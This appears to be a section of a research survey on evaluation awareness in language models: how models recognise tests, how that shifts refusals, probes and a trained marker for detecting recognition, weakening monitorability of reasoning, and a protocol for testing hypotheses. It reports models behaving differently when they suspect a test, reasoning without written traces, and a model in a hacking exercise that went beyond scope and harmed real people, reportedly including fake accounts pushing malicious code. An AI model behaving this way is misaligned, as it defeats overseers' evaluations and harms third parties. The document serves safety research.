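Suppressing test recognition doubled the rate for Qwen3, suggesting that some of its refusals depended on signs of a test. QwQ became safer, possibly because it had treated tests as harmless exercises. It also complied far more often (69.7%) when the university was obviously invented.

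A single switch doesn't fully explain Qwen3's results, because increasing recognition also raised its rate slightly. Editing the weights may have changed more than recognition. On two other sets of harmful requests, the edits did not significantly change how often the models complied, as judged by another model.

A simpler intervention is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding such a note greatly reduced a measured bias in almost all models. However, the note also said that the prompt was designed to test the model's behaviour, which could work as an instruction to be careful. The result doesn't show how much the models rely on recognising tests without being told.

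Such effects are inconsistent across studies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews one study in which inserting or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most a small effect on open models' answers.

### Finding out whether a model recognised a test

To compare how a model behaves when it recognises a test and when it doesn't, researchers need to know when it has recognised one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in each of six open models that partly separated test prompts from real conversations. But the models rarely mentioned tests, and a prompt's position along this direction hardly predicted when they would. Adding the direction to the activations of four of the models made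 them mention tests more often. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, but this doesn't show that it changes how safely the model acts.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test. The table shows how often the sign appeared, first with no information about the setting and then with a statement that this was an evaluation.

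| Prompts | No information | Told that it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Real conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The model treated almost every exam question as a test, but it marked real conversations as tests more often than it did a standard set of harmful requests. A prompt's source is therefore a poor guide to whether the model treats it as a test. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's earlier activations, but none of their methods, including ten linear classifiers, consistently did better than chance.

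This doesn't contradict Heidari and colleagues' result. Their classifier had to separate benchmark prompts from conversations, which differ in topic and style, so it could have succeeded without measuring what the model detected in a particular prompt.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. In an AISI comparison cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3%, down from 11.0%.

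AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) extends this concern to the newest models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At most 4% of the runs could show how the model behaves without that suspicion, so a simple comparison between the two groups would be very weak. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

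One of these properties is the need to write out difficult reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could presumably also recognise a test without mentioning it. The report adds that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were being monitored.

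Researchers may not know what difference it made that a model recognised a test. An audit of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test recognition to a choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether recognising the test made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

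### When a model mistakes real use for a test

Recognition can also be mistaken. In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

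Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So the belief that nobody is real can't be the only thing that switches on its harmful behaviour, and the model's stated reason may not be the cause. If the belief is one of the triggers, the incident looks like a false alarm by a detector.

Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from better training, but it may disappear if it came from the models getting better at recognising the test.

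None of these experiments identifies a component that switches good behaviour on. A model could have a constant tendency to refuse that later components amplify when it recognises a test. Suppressing recognition would then have the same effect as switching off a gated component. Distinguishing these explanations requires swapping activations between matched prompts that differ only in cues that suggest a test. If the components that promote refusal have the same output on both prompts, the difference in behaviour must arise later in the model.

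### A short protocol

1. Write down the prediction before running the new input. It should give the expected output of the component, its expected effect on the readout and the result that would refute the diagnosis.
2. Choose contexts in which the hypotheses disagree. For a head that may detect indentation, these could be code without indentation and prose with it. For behaviour that may depend on recognising a test, they could be the same task with and without signs of a test.
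3. Measure the output and the effect separately, and zero the component in each context.
4. Report the range tested, including the kinds of text, their lengths and the number of independent samples. For example: "In 1,000 news articles and 1,000 contracts of up to 2,000 tokens each, the head's output never exceeded a tenth of its average on code."
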